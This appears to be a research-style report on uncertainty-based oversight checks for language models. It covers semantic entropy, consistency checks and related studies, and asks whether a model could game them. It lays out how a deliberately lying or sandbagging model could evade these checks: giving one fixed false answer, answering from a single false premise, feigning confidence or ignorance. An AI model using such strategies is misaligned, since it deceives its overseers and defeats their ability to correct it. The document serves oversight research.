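# Could a capable model game the uncertainty checks used to oversee it?

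## What uncertainty checks are and what gaming them would mean

An uncertainty check is a test that uses a sign of a language model's uncertainty to decide whether to trust its answer. For example, the model may give a different answer when asked again, contradict itself on a related question, or report low confidence. Its internal activity may also resemble the activity that usually goes with mistakes. The overseer is the person or other program that uses the result to accept the answer, send it for review or block it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on this general kind of oversight, including monitoring during use. Researchers built most uncertainty checks to catch honest mistakes, and these checks may or may not catch a model that gets answers wrong on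 purpose.

### Why uncertainty goes with error

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) give the example of a model completing a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, with probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is −Σ p log p, or about 0.90 here. If one word had a probability of 0.9, the entropy would be closer to 0.4.

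When a model doesn't know a fact, its answers tend to vary widely across repeated attempts. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't stored, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give a blank the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing gives a better expected score. The model's uncertainty then shows more in how much its guesses vary than in how they are worded.

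This is the logic behind most of the checks. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, applies it to repeated sampling. An uncertain model gives different answers on different samples, so agreement is evidence of correctness. It isn't very strong evidence, though. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons that held the model fixed, letting the model reason before answering made its wrong answers more likely to coincide. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured rank correlations between agreement and correctness of only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that more agreement always went with a correct answer. All of this concerns models making ordinary mistakes.

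### Four kinds of check

The simplest uncertainty check is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much its answers vary. Semantic entropy, a well-known measure of this variation, counts different meanings instead of different wordings. In a consistency check, the question is reworded, or the model is asked related questions whose answers should fit with the original answer. Pesaranghader and Li imagine a model that puts a company's profit for the same quarter at $3.7 billion under one wording and $4.1 billion under another.

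The overseer can also ask the model for its stated confidence, the probability it gives that its answer is right, or train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that estimates a property such as confidence or dishonesty from the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to each token.

| Check | Least access that suffices | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Text | One run per repeat |
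| Rephrased or related questions | Text | One run per question |
| Stated confidence | Text | Little beyond the answer itself |
| Probe | Activations | Little per answer, once trained |

Checks that use token probabilities need an intermediate level of access. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called P(True), in which the overseer shows the model a question with the model's own proposed answer and reads the probability it assigns to the word "True". This resembles stated confidence but doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. Probes need deeper access, and Pesaranghader and Li note that monitoring internal states suits in-house teams better than external validators. An outside auditor may therefore have only the checks that work on text.

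*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates text-only methods that ask the model for its own assessment from those that compare repeated or altered runs. A model that can write a false answer can also misstate its confidence in that answer. Agreement across runs is harder to fake in principle, because no single output determines it.

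### From score to decision

Each check yields a score, and the overseer needs a threshold to act on it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) treats the choice between accepting an answer and sending it for review as a comparison of expected losses. Suppose an undetected error is a loss of 100 and a review is a loss of 5. If p is the probability that the answer is right, accepting it has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), which is less than 5 only when p exceeds 0.95. If a mistake would be irreversible and no reviewer could determine whether the answer is right, the overseer might block it instead.

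*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports how such a gate performs. Its best method, at a threshold of 0.53, let 62% of answers through without review, and 95% of those were correct. Of the answers sent for human review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. So for every hundred answers, about sixteen errors went to a reviewer and three got through unreviewed. A deliberate falsehood would also get through if its confidence score were high enough.

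A small example illustrates the usual measures of how well a check works. Suppose a model answers twenty questions and gets fifteen right. It reports 90% confidence in ten of its answers, nine of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other ten, six of which are right. Its confidence is calibrated, meaning that its accuracy matches its confidence at each level.

Now suppose the overseer flags every answer at 60%. That catches four of the five wrong answers, a hit rate of 80%. It also flags six of the fifteen right answers, so the false-positive rate is 40% and the correct-clearance rate is 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-clearance rate, here 70%.

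AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random wrong answer looks more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The example has 75 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong one has the lower confidence in 36 pairs and ties in 33, which gives (36 + 16.5) / 75 = 0.70. (The match with balanced accuracy arises because the confidence takes only two values.)

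Calibration alone is not enough because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a constant score can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If the model had reported 75% for all twenty answers, its calibration would have been perfect but its AUROC would have been 0.5. In practice, stated confidence is often poorly calibrated too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories and found that they routinely report confidence of 90% or more but are right much less often. The size of the problem depended on how the graders scored the answers, but a substantial number of confident errors remained under every scoring method.

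A good headline figure can also hide a practical problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report a lie-detection probe with an AUROC of 0.995, a hit rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 3%. If that false-positive rate held in use, a service producing a million honest answers a day would raise 30,000 false alarms. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, whereas a demanding accuracy target depends only on the highest-scored answers, as *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* observes. A falsehood told with full confidence would be among those answers.

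The larger limitation here is that each figure describes the errors in the test set. If, among the twenty answers above, the one wrong answer at 90% was deliberate and the other four wrong answers were guesses, the check would catch four of the five errors, or 80%, but miss the only deliberate one.

### Ignorance, false belief and deliberate falsehood

A model can give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, because it has learned something false, or because it has the correct information but gives a false answer anyway. The text alone may not show which. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model claiming that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The same sentence could have any of three causes. The model may have only completed a plausible sentence. It may have contrary evidence but agree with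 the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve.

Repeated sampling works best when a model doesn't know the answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed their method at what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They explicitly exclude errors learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies in pursuit of a reward, and write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

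Uncertainty checks already have trouble with sincere false beliefs. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) observes that errors from wrong internal knowledge usually come with low uncertainty. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) sorts errors by whether the model repeats the same wrong answer and whether it assigns that answer high probability. Errors with both features are "entrenched", and neither agreement between answers nor token probability exposes them. Chauhan puts both misconceptions and lies in this category, but the experiments used ordinary question-answering errors, so the classification of lies is based on reasoning about what a lie would look like.

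Ignorance also doesn't always make a model's answers vary. When Chauhan gave models questions that have no answer, about nine in ten responses were confident fabrications. For one model, GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores did worse than chance at ranking right and wrong responses. An overseer therefore can't infer from a consistent, confident answer that the model knows anything about the matter.

Identifying a deliberate falsehood requires some account of what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a "knowing falsehood" as a statement the model believes to be false, and accept three kinds of evidence for the belief:

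- the conversation itself contains clear evidence of the truth, such as the output of a tool;
- the model gives the true answer once the experimenter removes a pressure to lie;
- the model could not have done well in training without absorbing the fact.

In one test, two models that researchers trained for the purpose both deny having a particular hidden goal, and one of them is lying. With the models' reasoning removed, reading the two transcripts would not help someone tell which one.

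A model that knows the right answer can still give a wrong one without doing so deliberately. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first established that models could answer a question correctly, then varied the prompt in ordinary, non-manipulative ways. The models still made some errors with high certainty, at rates between 9% and 43%, though nothing in the set-up gave them a reason to lie. Shi and colleagues therefore call a deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects the output on that basis. "Deliberate" is best read in this functional sense, which requires no view on whether models have minds.

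### Two ways to game a check

A model games an uncertainty check when it manipulates the signs of uncertainty that the check measures so that the overseer draws the wrong conclusion. One way is to appear sure of a falsehood. Shi and colleagues list feigned confidence and concealed doubt among the forms of strategic deception. The extreme case is a strategically consistent model, which chooses a false answer and repeats it however often someone asks and however they word the question. The answer passes the check's threshold, so the overseer accepts it.

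The other way to game a check is to appear ignorant of something the model knows. This is a form of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. The check may correctly flag the wrong answer, but the overseer may still conclude that the model lacks an ability it is hiding. If that ability is dangerous, the overseer might then relax the safeguards against it.

Feigning ignorance and passing off a falsehood as knowledge call for opposite behaviour. A model pretending not to know a birthday would be more convincing if it varied its guesses, as the honestly ignorant model did, because repeating one wrong date looks more like a misconception. To pass off a falsehood as knowledge, it would need to give the same answer every time. Later sections examine each of the abilities this would require.

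The model must first know the truth well enough to avoid it, then give the same false answer across separate runs. These runs usually share no memory, so only the model itself or the question can keep the answers consistent. A model that gives its chosen answer 90% of the time will produce ten matching answers in a row only about 35% of the time, and it needs 99% reliability to do so nine times in ten. Related questions make the task harder because the false answer has to fit with the model's answers to anything else the overseer might ask.

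The model must also report about as much confidence as it does when it is right, since an unusual number could attract attention. Finally, it must leave no internal trace that a probe can read. How much of this a model needs depends on what the overseer can access. For example, the internal trace doesn't matter if the auditor sees only text.

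## Disagreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, is the best-known measure of disagreement between repeated answers. It compares meanings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

### How the calculation works

The method has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question K times in separate runs. Farquhar and colleagues used ten runs in their main experiments.
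2. Put answers that mean the same thing in the same group. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group, most simply as its share of the K answers.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p log p.
5. Compare H with a threshold. If H is higher, the overseer rejects the answer or sends it for review.

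Farquhar and colleagues grouped answers by having another language model, GPT-3.5, judge whether one answer entailed another in the context of the question. These judgements can wrongly separate answers or wrongly merge them. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The software put these in different groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain. In another case, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to the question of what encephalitis inflames, a kind of mistake that hides real disagreement.

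A fuller version of step 3 weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its tokens, adjusted for length, then scales the groups' probabilities to add up to 1. Simple counting performed about as well and needs only the text of the answers. In a blog post on the paper, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, and suggest that about five samples are enough.

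### Ten answers to one question

Suppose an overseer asks a model ten times for the year in which a company was founded. Four different models might respond as follows.

| Model | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but unsure | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Lying, with a newly invented year each time | 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 |
| Lying, with one fixed false year | 10 | 0 |
| Honest and knows the year | 10 | 0 |

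The first figure is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1). Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and ten different answers would give the maximum of ln 10, about 2.30 nats.

A threshold of 1 would flag a model that makes up a different lie each time, although the overseer would probably mistake the lying for ignorance. No threshold can separate a model that repeats the same lie from one that knows the correct answer and gives it. Token probabilities don't help, because when all the answers fall into one group, dividing by the total gives that group a probability of exactly 1 and the entropy is 0, however low the probabilities of the individual answers.

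A lying model doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to pass. Correct answers sometimes differ in trivial ways, as with BSkyB, so a usable threshold has to allow some variation. If one answer in ten differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.4, a model that gives its chosen answer 95% of the time would pass about 91% of the time, compared with 60% if the overseer required ten identical answers.

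The ten runs can give the same false answer without exchanging messages or sharing memory. They all use the same network and the same question, so they start from the same probability distribution over answers. If that distribution puts nearly all its weight on one false year, nearly every run will produce that year. Police question suspects separately because suspects who haven't agreed on a story tend to contradict each other, but the ten runs are more like one suspect who is asked the same question ten times and forgets each reply. That suspect will repeat a lie if something about the question always leads to it, but their answers will scatter if they have to pick an arbitrary year, because no year stands out.

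The method's stated scope excludes lies and other consistent errors. In the University of Oxford press release *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Farquhar considers failures most dangerous when a system is confident and systematic.

### How well it works on ordinary errors

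Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five question sets that ranged from trivia to biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. They calculated entropy from the ten sampled answers and tested whether it predicted that an eleventh answer, sampled with very little randomness to represent the model's best answer, was wrong. The average AUROC across the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations.

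These scores count every wrong answer, including consistent mistakes that the method was not meant to catch, so 0.790 probably understates how well the method finds confabulations. The score also suggests that confabulations made up a large share of those models' errors.

The method can also be applied to longer text. Software split short biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of GPT-4's new answers to those questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

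Some results on newer models are considerably weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, with five sampled answers per question. The table shows the AUROC of four of these methods, averaged over the question-answering datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
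| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of a single answer. It beat semantic entropy on all four models, even though it doesn't need repeated answers.

The repeated answers contained more information than semantic entropy used. Semantic entropy measures only how spread out the samples are, whereas SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples to check whether they supported the answer the model had given. On mathematical word problems, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 and 0.77 with the two Llama models, while semantic entropy scored 0.51 and 0.52, barely better than guessing.

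The 2024 and 2026 figures aren't directly comparable because the models, the questions and the number of samples all changed. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy on factual questions with two fairly recent models, one of which was Qwen3 8B. That is well above the 0.59 that Li and colleagues report for the same model on a broader mix of questions. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found higher semantic entropy for correct answers, the opposite of what the check assumes, but its test was small, with 600 responses from models with at most 3 billion parameters. Overall, semantic entropy seems moderately useful for catching ordinary errors, and its performance depends a lot on the model, the task and the implementation.

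### Consistent mistakes without any strategy

A unanimous answer can easily be false without any deception. Ma and colleagues examined questions on which all the sampled answers agreed, so that semantic entropy was zero. With Qwen3 8B, about 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong on short factual questions in Chinese, and about 25% were wrong on TriviaQA, which contains English trivia questions. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the shares were 23% and 14%. Larger models may not fix this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that repeated identical errors stay as common or become more common as models grow, and that four representative detection methods all have trouble detecting them.

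Part of the cause may be the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. A check that only compares samples gives every answer to those questions the same score, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. In a separate comparison, Qwen3 14B's answers fell into a single group on 1% of questions before assistant training and on 28.5% after. Liu traces the loss of variety mainly to the stage where a model learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Making the sampling more random hardly helped.

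The size of this effect is uncertain. The share of unanimous questions was only 5.5% for a Llama model and 1% for a Mistral model, and the Qwen model's share rose from 40% to 79% when its answers were grouped differently. Still, a model can acquire much of the consistency a liar would need as a side effect of ordinary training.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to say "I don't know" does so with low entropy, just as it states a fact it is sure of. A check that measures only entropy therefore can't distinguish the two, although a person reading the answers could.

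Semantic entropy does worst on misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared it with probes on TruthfulQA. On the four models for which they report both figures, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 and the probes 0.80 to 0.94. For Qwen2 7B, the figures were 0.58 and 0.94. Their explanation is that the model confidently asserts the misconception, so anything computed from its outputs reflects its belief and carries little information about whether that belief is correct.

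The comparison suggests that a model's activations can contain evidence of an error that repeated sampling misses, but it doesn't show that probes are better in general. On three datasets more ordinary than TruthfulQA, P(True), which also relies on the model's output, scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2 7B, about the same as a classifier using the model's activations. The probes also had advantages on TruthfulQA that an overseer might lack. They were trained on labelled examples and applied to right and wrong answers that the researchers had prepared, whereas an overseer would have to judge answers the model wrote.

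Errors most resemble deliberate falsehoods when the model has the right information. In one example from Simhi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after being told to be truthful and accurate. Across three measures of certainty, they found that models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of such errors. With semantic entropy alone, the share for Mistral 7B was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. For the version trained to follow instructions, the shares were 23% and 31%.

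These figures depend on the threshold between certain and uncertain answers. Simhi and colleagues chose the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each, so an overseer with a laxer threshold would miss more errors. They also checked whether the confident errors were just noise. Between pairs of prompt styles on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors overlapped by 13% to 27%, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. So some questions produce confident errors fairly reliably.

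### Flattery and instructed lies

No published study seems to have tested semantic entropy on models instructed or trained to lie. The nearest evidence concerns flattery, in which a model endorses a user's false belief to please them. *Yes-Man*, an anonymous manuscript, describes a small experiment on this with two versions of Google's Gemma 3. Each of its 30 prompts combined a factual error with pressure to agree. In one, a supposed chief surgeon asks the model to confirm that the heart has three chambers. The models answered each prompt five times when told to be submissive and agreeable, and five times when told to seek the truth and correct false premises.

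Under the truth-seeking instruction, both models corrected the error on all 30 prompts. Under the agreeable one, the smaller model endorsed the falsehood about 93% of the time and the larger one about 70%. Yet semantic entropy was exactly zero in 111 of the 120 combinations of model, instruction and prompt. A rule that flagged any entropy above 0.1 caught none of the smaller model's false endorsements and 20% of the larger one's. Even when entropy was above zero, the different groups of answers nearly always contained the same position on the facts, expressed differently.

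This fits the ten-sample example well. The models' corrections under the second instruction are also evidence that they had the right information, which is the kind of evidence Hollinsworth and colleagues accept for a knowing falsehood. But the experiment probably exaggerates how often entropy falls to zero. It sampled answers less randomly than the original method, and it grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) instead of by mutual entailment. In Liu's tests, grouping by embeddings raised the share of unanimous questions to 79%. The experiment also covered only two models from one family. It is best taken as a demonstration that the failure can happen, and it gives little evidence of how often it would.

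The manuscript instead proposes asking the question again under the truth-seeking instruction and flagging any answer that changes. This caught every false endorsement, but the experiment's design almost guaranteed this, because one instruction caused the flattery and the other removed it. If a model had its own reason to lie, changing the instruction might not change its answer.

When a model gives in to a user, it may be flattering them or it may have been unsure all along. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes how to separate these explanations by measuring the entropy of the model's answers before anyone applies pressure. If the answers already varied, the model may have deferred to someone who seemed to know better. If they were consistent and then changed, uncertainty is a less plausible explanation. An overseer could use this approach when the source of pressure is known and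 can be removed, as with an opinionated user. It helps less with a model that gives the same false answer from the start, because there is no change to observe.

### Attempts at repair

The most direct repair is to distinguish between unanimous answers. Ma and colleagues try to do this using logits, the raw scores that a network gives to every possible next token. Converting logits into probabilities keeps only the differences between them, so two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 get the same relative probabilities as two with logits of 12 and 11. The overall level of the logits may still be informative, because earlier research found that networks tend to produce larger logits for material like their training data.

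Semantic Energy uses this lost information. It samples and groups the answers as before. For each answer in a group, it averages −z over the tokens, where z is the logit of the token the model chose. It then adds up the group's averages and divides by the number of samples. The result is the group's energy, and low energy means high confidence. The energy can differ between two questions even if the sampled answers to each question all agree.

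Semantic Energy raised the AUROC modestly, by 3 to 6 percentage points overall across two models and two datasets. On unanimous answers, where semantic entropy always scores 0.50, it scored between 0.59 and 0.67. Ma and colleagues warn that logits are an imperfect measure of confidence, since the standard training objective doesn't fix their overall level. Liu got a similar result with the entropy of the individual token probabilities, which needs only one run and scored about 0.60 on the unanimous questions.

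Both tests used ordinary factual questions, so the errors weren't deliberate, and it isn't clear how well either repair would detect lies. Semantic Energy works if errors tend to occur on unfamiliar material, but when a model lies about a subject it knows well, its logits might be as high as for a true answer. However, the model also knows the true answer, and competition between the two might lower the false answer's logits. An experiment could settle this by having models tell the truth and lie about the same known facts, then comparing the energy of the two sets of answers.

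Other repairs use evidence beyond one model's repeated answers to the same prompt. *Too Consistent to Detect* proposes a "cross-model probe" to detect repeated errors. Semantic entropy probes estimate the entropy from the activations in a single run, which takes much less computation than sampling. Cho and colleagues point out that these probes still measure uncertainty, not correctness. Farquhar and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the question as well as the random seed, as a form of cross-examination.

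## Consistency across rephrased and related questions

When an overseer repeats a question word for word, a lying model can more easily give the same answer each time. Consistency checks make this harder by varying the prompt. In the simplest checks, the overseer rewords the question. In more demanding ones, the overseer keeps the question but changes the text around it. In the most demanding ones, the overseer asks different questions whose answers constrain each other, such as how likely a bill is to pass and how likely it is to fail.

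### Rewording and neutral context

Rewording a question can expose an answer that depends on irrelevant details. In Pesaranghader and Li's example, the answer about a company's profit changed with the phrasing. The main difficulty is that a paraphrase can change the meaning. "Did Anna sue Ben?" and "Did Ben sue Anna?" use the same words, but a model that answers them differently may be right both times. Language models often write the paraphrases, so these mistakes can go unnoticed.

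Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, instead leave the question unchanged and put an irrelevant sentence before it. For example, they put a sentence about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The added sentence must stay on the same broad topic, reveal nothing about the answer, and do more than restate the question.

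They call their measure cross-contextual consistency, or C3. (A test for sandbagging, covered in a later section, has nearly the same name.) They sample 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, then compare the two distributions:

C3 = 1 − D(original answers, answers with added context)

D is a distance between 0 and 1. The main version uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. If the context makes no difference, D is close to 0 and C3 is close to 1.

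Suppose a model answers 1992 every time an overseer asks the original question, but only half the time when a sentence of context is added. Semantic entropy on the original question would be zero, but C3 would fall. C3 can therefore detect some unanimous answers that repeated sampling misses. However, C3 also treats a model as perfectly consistent if its guesses scatter in the same way with and without the context, so an overseer should also check how widely the answers spread.

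Wu, Jiang and Aragam tested C3 on six benchmarks. The table gives each check's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models.

| Benchmark | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |
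| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |

C3 had the highest average on every benchmark, but its lead over simple repetition was sometimes small. On the statistics questions, it did better than repetition for 12 of the 16 models and worse for the other four. Paraphrasing is a more elaborate check than repetition, but it did slightly worse on all six benchmarks.

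The added sentences seem to have been roughly neutral, since they didn't systematically raise or lower accuracy in a separate test of 26 models on the statistics questions. The main practical drawback is that each question takes 60 runs, 30 under each condition. Results settled down after about 20 samples, so a version with fewer runs might work nearly as well.

These experiments covered ordinary errors and measured correctness, not honesty. Wu, Jiang and Aragam warn that a model can be consistent and still wrong. They found a sizeable group of statistics questions that models tended to get wrong in the same way whatever the context, which may partly explain why C3 did little better than chance there.

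A deliberate lie could survive in the same way. If a model has a fixed false answer to a question, a sentence about a castle gives it no reason to change that answer. C3 might do better against a model that makes up an arbitrary falsehood each time, because a different context could lead to a different falsehood.

### Questions that constrain each other

An overseer may be unable to judge any single answer but still know a rule that the correct answers must obey. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such rules to test models on questions that people can't answer reliably. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

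Under each rule, if the questions meet a certain condition, the true answers must meet a certain requirement. When a model's answers don't meet it, at least one of them is wrong, although the overseer can't tell which. Sometimes the overseer can also work out the minimum size of the error. For example, if a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 45% chance of not happening, the total is 115% instead of 100%. The two errors must add up to at least 15 percentage points, so at least one of the estimates is off by 7.5 points or more.

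Fluri and colleagues tried this on a superhuman chess program, Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't affect the rating. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

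The language models they tested, which are now several years old, made cruder mistakes. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse in later years, which is impossible for a record. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record longer.

Even very capable systems can contradict themselves, but an overseer may have to search for the contradictions. In the chess experiment, an algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. A contradiction proves that there is an error, but a model could pass every consistency test and still give false answers.

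Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could also detect lies, assuming that consistency is easier for a model that tells the truth. They didn't test this assumption, and the case for using these checks against deception depends heavily on it.

### Contradiction as a sign of deception

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) try to measure deception more directly in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*. They treat a mismatch between a model's answers to a complex question and a simpler version of it as a sign of deception. They borrow the idea from psychology, where simple questions are thought more likely to reveal what people believe because they take less mental effort.

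Their puzzles list which fictional people can contact which others. If Maria can contact Tom, she can also contact anyone Tom can. The researchers build a chain of people, remove one link and ask whether the first person can contact the last. Then, in the same conversation, they ask about two people who are closer together but on opposite sides of the missing link. The correct answer to both questions is no.

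A model that gets the long question wrong and the short one right has contradicted itself. The "deceptive behaviour score" is the probability of this pattern. To stop a preference for the word "yes" from distorting the score, the researchers also ask whether the first person *cannot* contact the last, and take the geometric mean of the two results.

The test covered 16 models and chains of 3 to 80 people. With ten people, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.62, GPT-4o scored 0.28 and o4-mini scored 0. Scores generally rose as the chains got longer, although some weaker models fell back to guessing on the longest ones.

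A second measure, the "deceptive intention score", compares a model's accuracy on complete and broken chains to show whether it tends to invent links or overlook them. Models that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other, with a rank correlation above 0.69.

Wu, Du and colleagues acknowledge that neither score establishes deception by itself. A model might contradict itself because it can solve short puzzles but has to guess on long ones. It might favour one kind of answer because of a systematic mistake. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception.

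This argument doesn't rule out a lack of skill. A model might handle short chains well but lose track of long ones, and assume a chain is complete whenever it gets lost. It would score high on both measures without a motive to mislead. Reversing the question wouldn't help, because the model is biased toward judging the chain complete rather than toward answering "yes".

Some of the results fit this explanation at least as well as deception. The scores rose with difficulty, as they would if models were getting lost. The researchers also gave two models a reason to mislead by adding a message from a user who strongly suspected that a path existed. This made the models more inclined to invent links but barely changed how often they contradicted themselves. When the researchers read the written reasoning of two other models, they found no stated intention to deceive. In one case, the model had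 included a made-up link in a long list of real ones, which could be a lie or a mistake.

The measure also misses a model that strategically gives the same false answer to the long and short questions, because its behaviour score is near zero. Wu, Du and colleagues define deception as strategic inconsistency and classify consistent falsehoods as hallucinations, so a model that lied carefully enough to stay consistent would be classified as hallucinating rather than deceiving.

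Farquhar and colleagues interpret variation between answers as a sign of ignorance, whereas this measure counts a contradiction as a sign of deception. Either interpretation can be right in a given case. An overseer who sees only the contradiction can tell that something is wrong, but not why.

### Five questions about one lie

Suppose a company started in 1987, but a model gives the year as 1992. The overseer doesn't know the right year, so they ask five more questions whose answers depend on it.

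| Question | True answer | Answer if the company started in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| How old was the company in 2002? | 15 | 10 |
| Was it operating in 1990? | Yes | No |
| In which decade did it start? | 1980s | 1990s |
| In which year did it turn 25? | 2012 | 2017 |
| Did it start before the Soviet Union dissolved? | Yes | No |

Suppose first that the model has to lie on each question separately, and that it slips and tells the truth with probability 0.2 each time. Any slip contradicts its original answer. If the slips are independent, the chance that it lies on all five questions is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the overseer catches it 67% of the time.

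If the model answers every question by reasoning from the premise that the company started in 1992, all its answers come from the right-hand column, which contains no contradictions. The overseer never catches it by comparing answers, however many questions they ask.

The 67% figure also depends on the assumed slip rate and on slips being independent. If the model slips on only 5% of questions, an overseer who asks five questions would catch a lie 23% of the time, and would need 45 questions to reach 90%. Slips might also cluster on particular lies. If a model never slips on four out of five lies but slips on every question about the fifth, its average slip rate is still 20%, but the overseer would catch only 20% of its lies.

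Honest models can also fail this check by mistake. If one gets 5% of the follow-up questions wrong in a way that contradicts its first answer, it will fail the five-question check 23% of the time. A failure is a good reason to review the answer, but it is good evidence of lying only if honest models rarely fail.

### Answers from one false picture

The false answers in the table are consistent with each other because they describe a possible situation, though not the real one. A purely logical rule holds in every possible situation, so if all of a model's answers are true of one possible situation, no purely logical check can find a contradiction between them.

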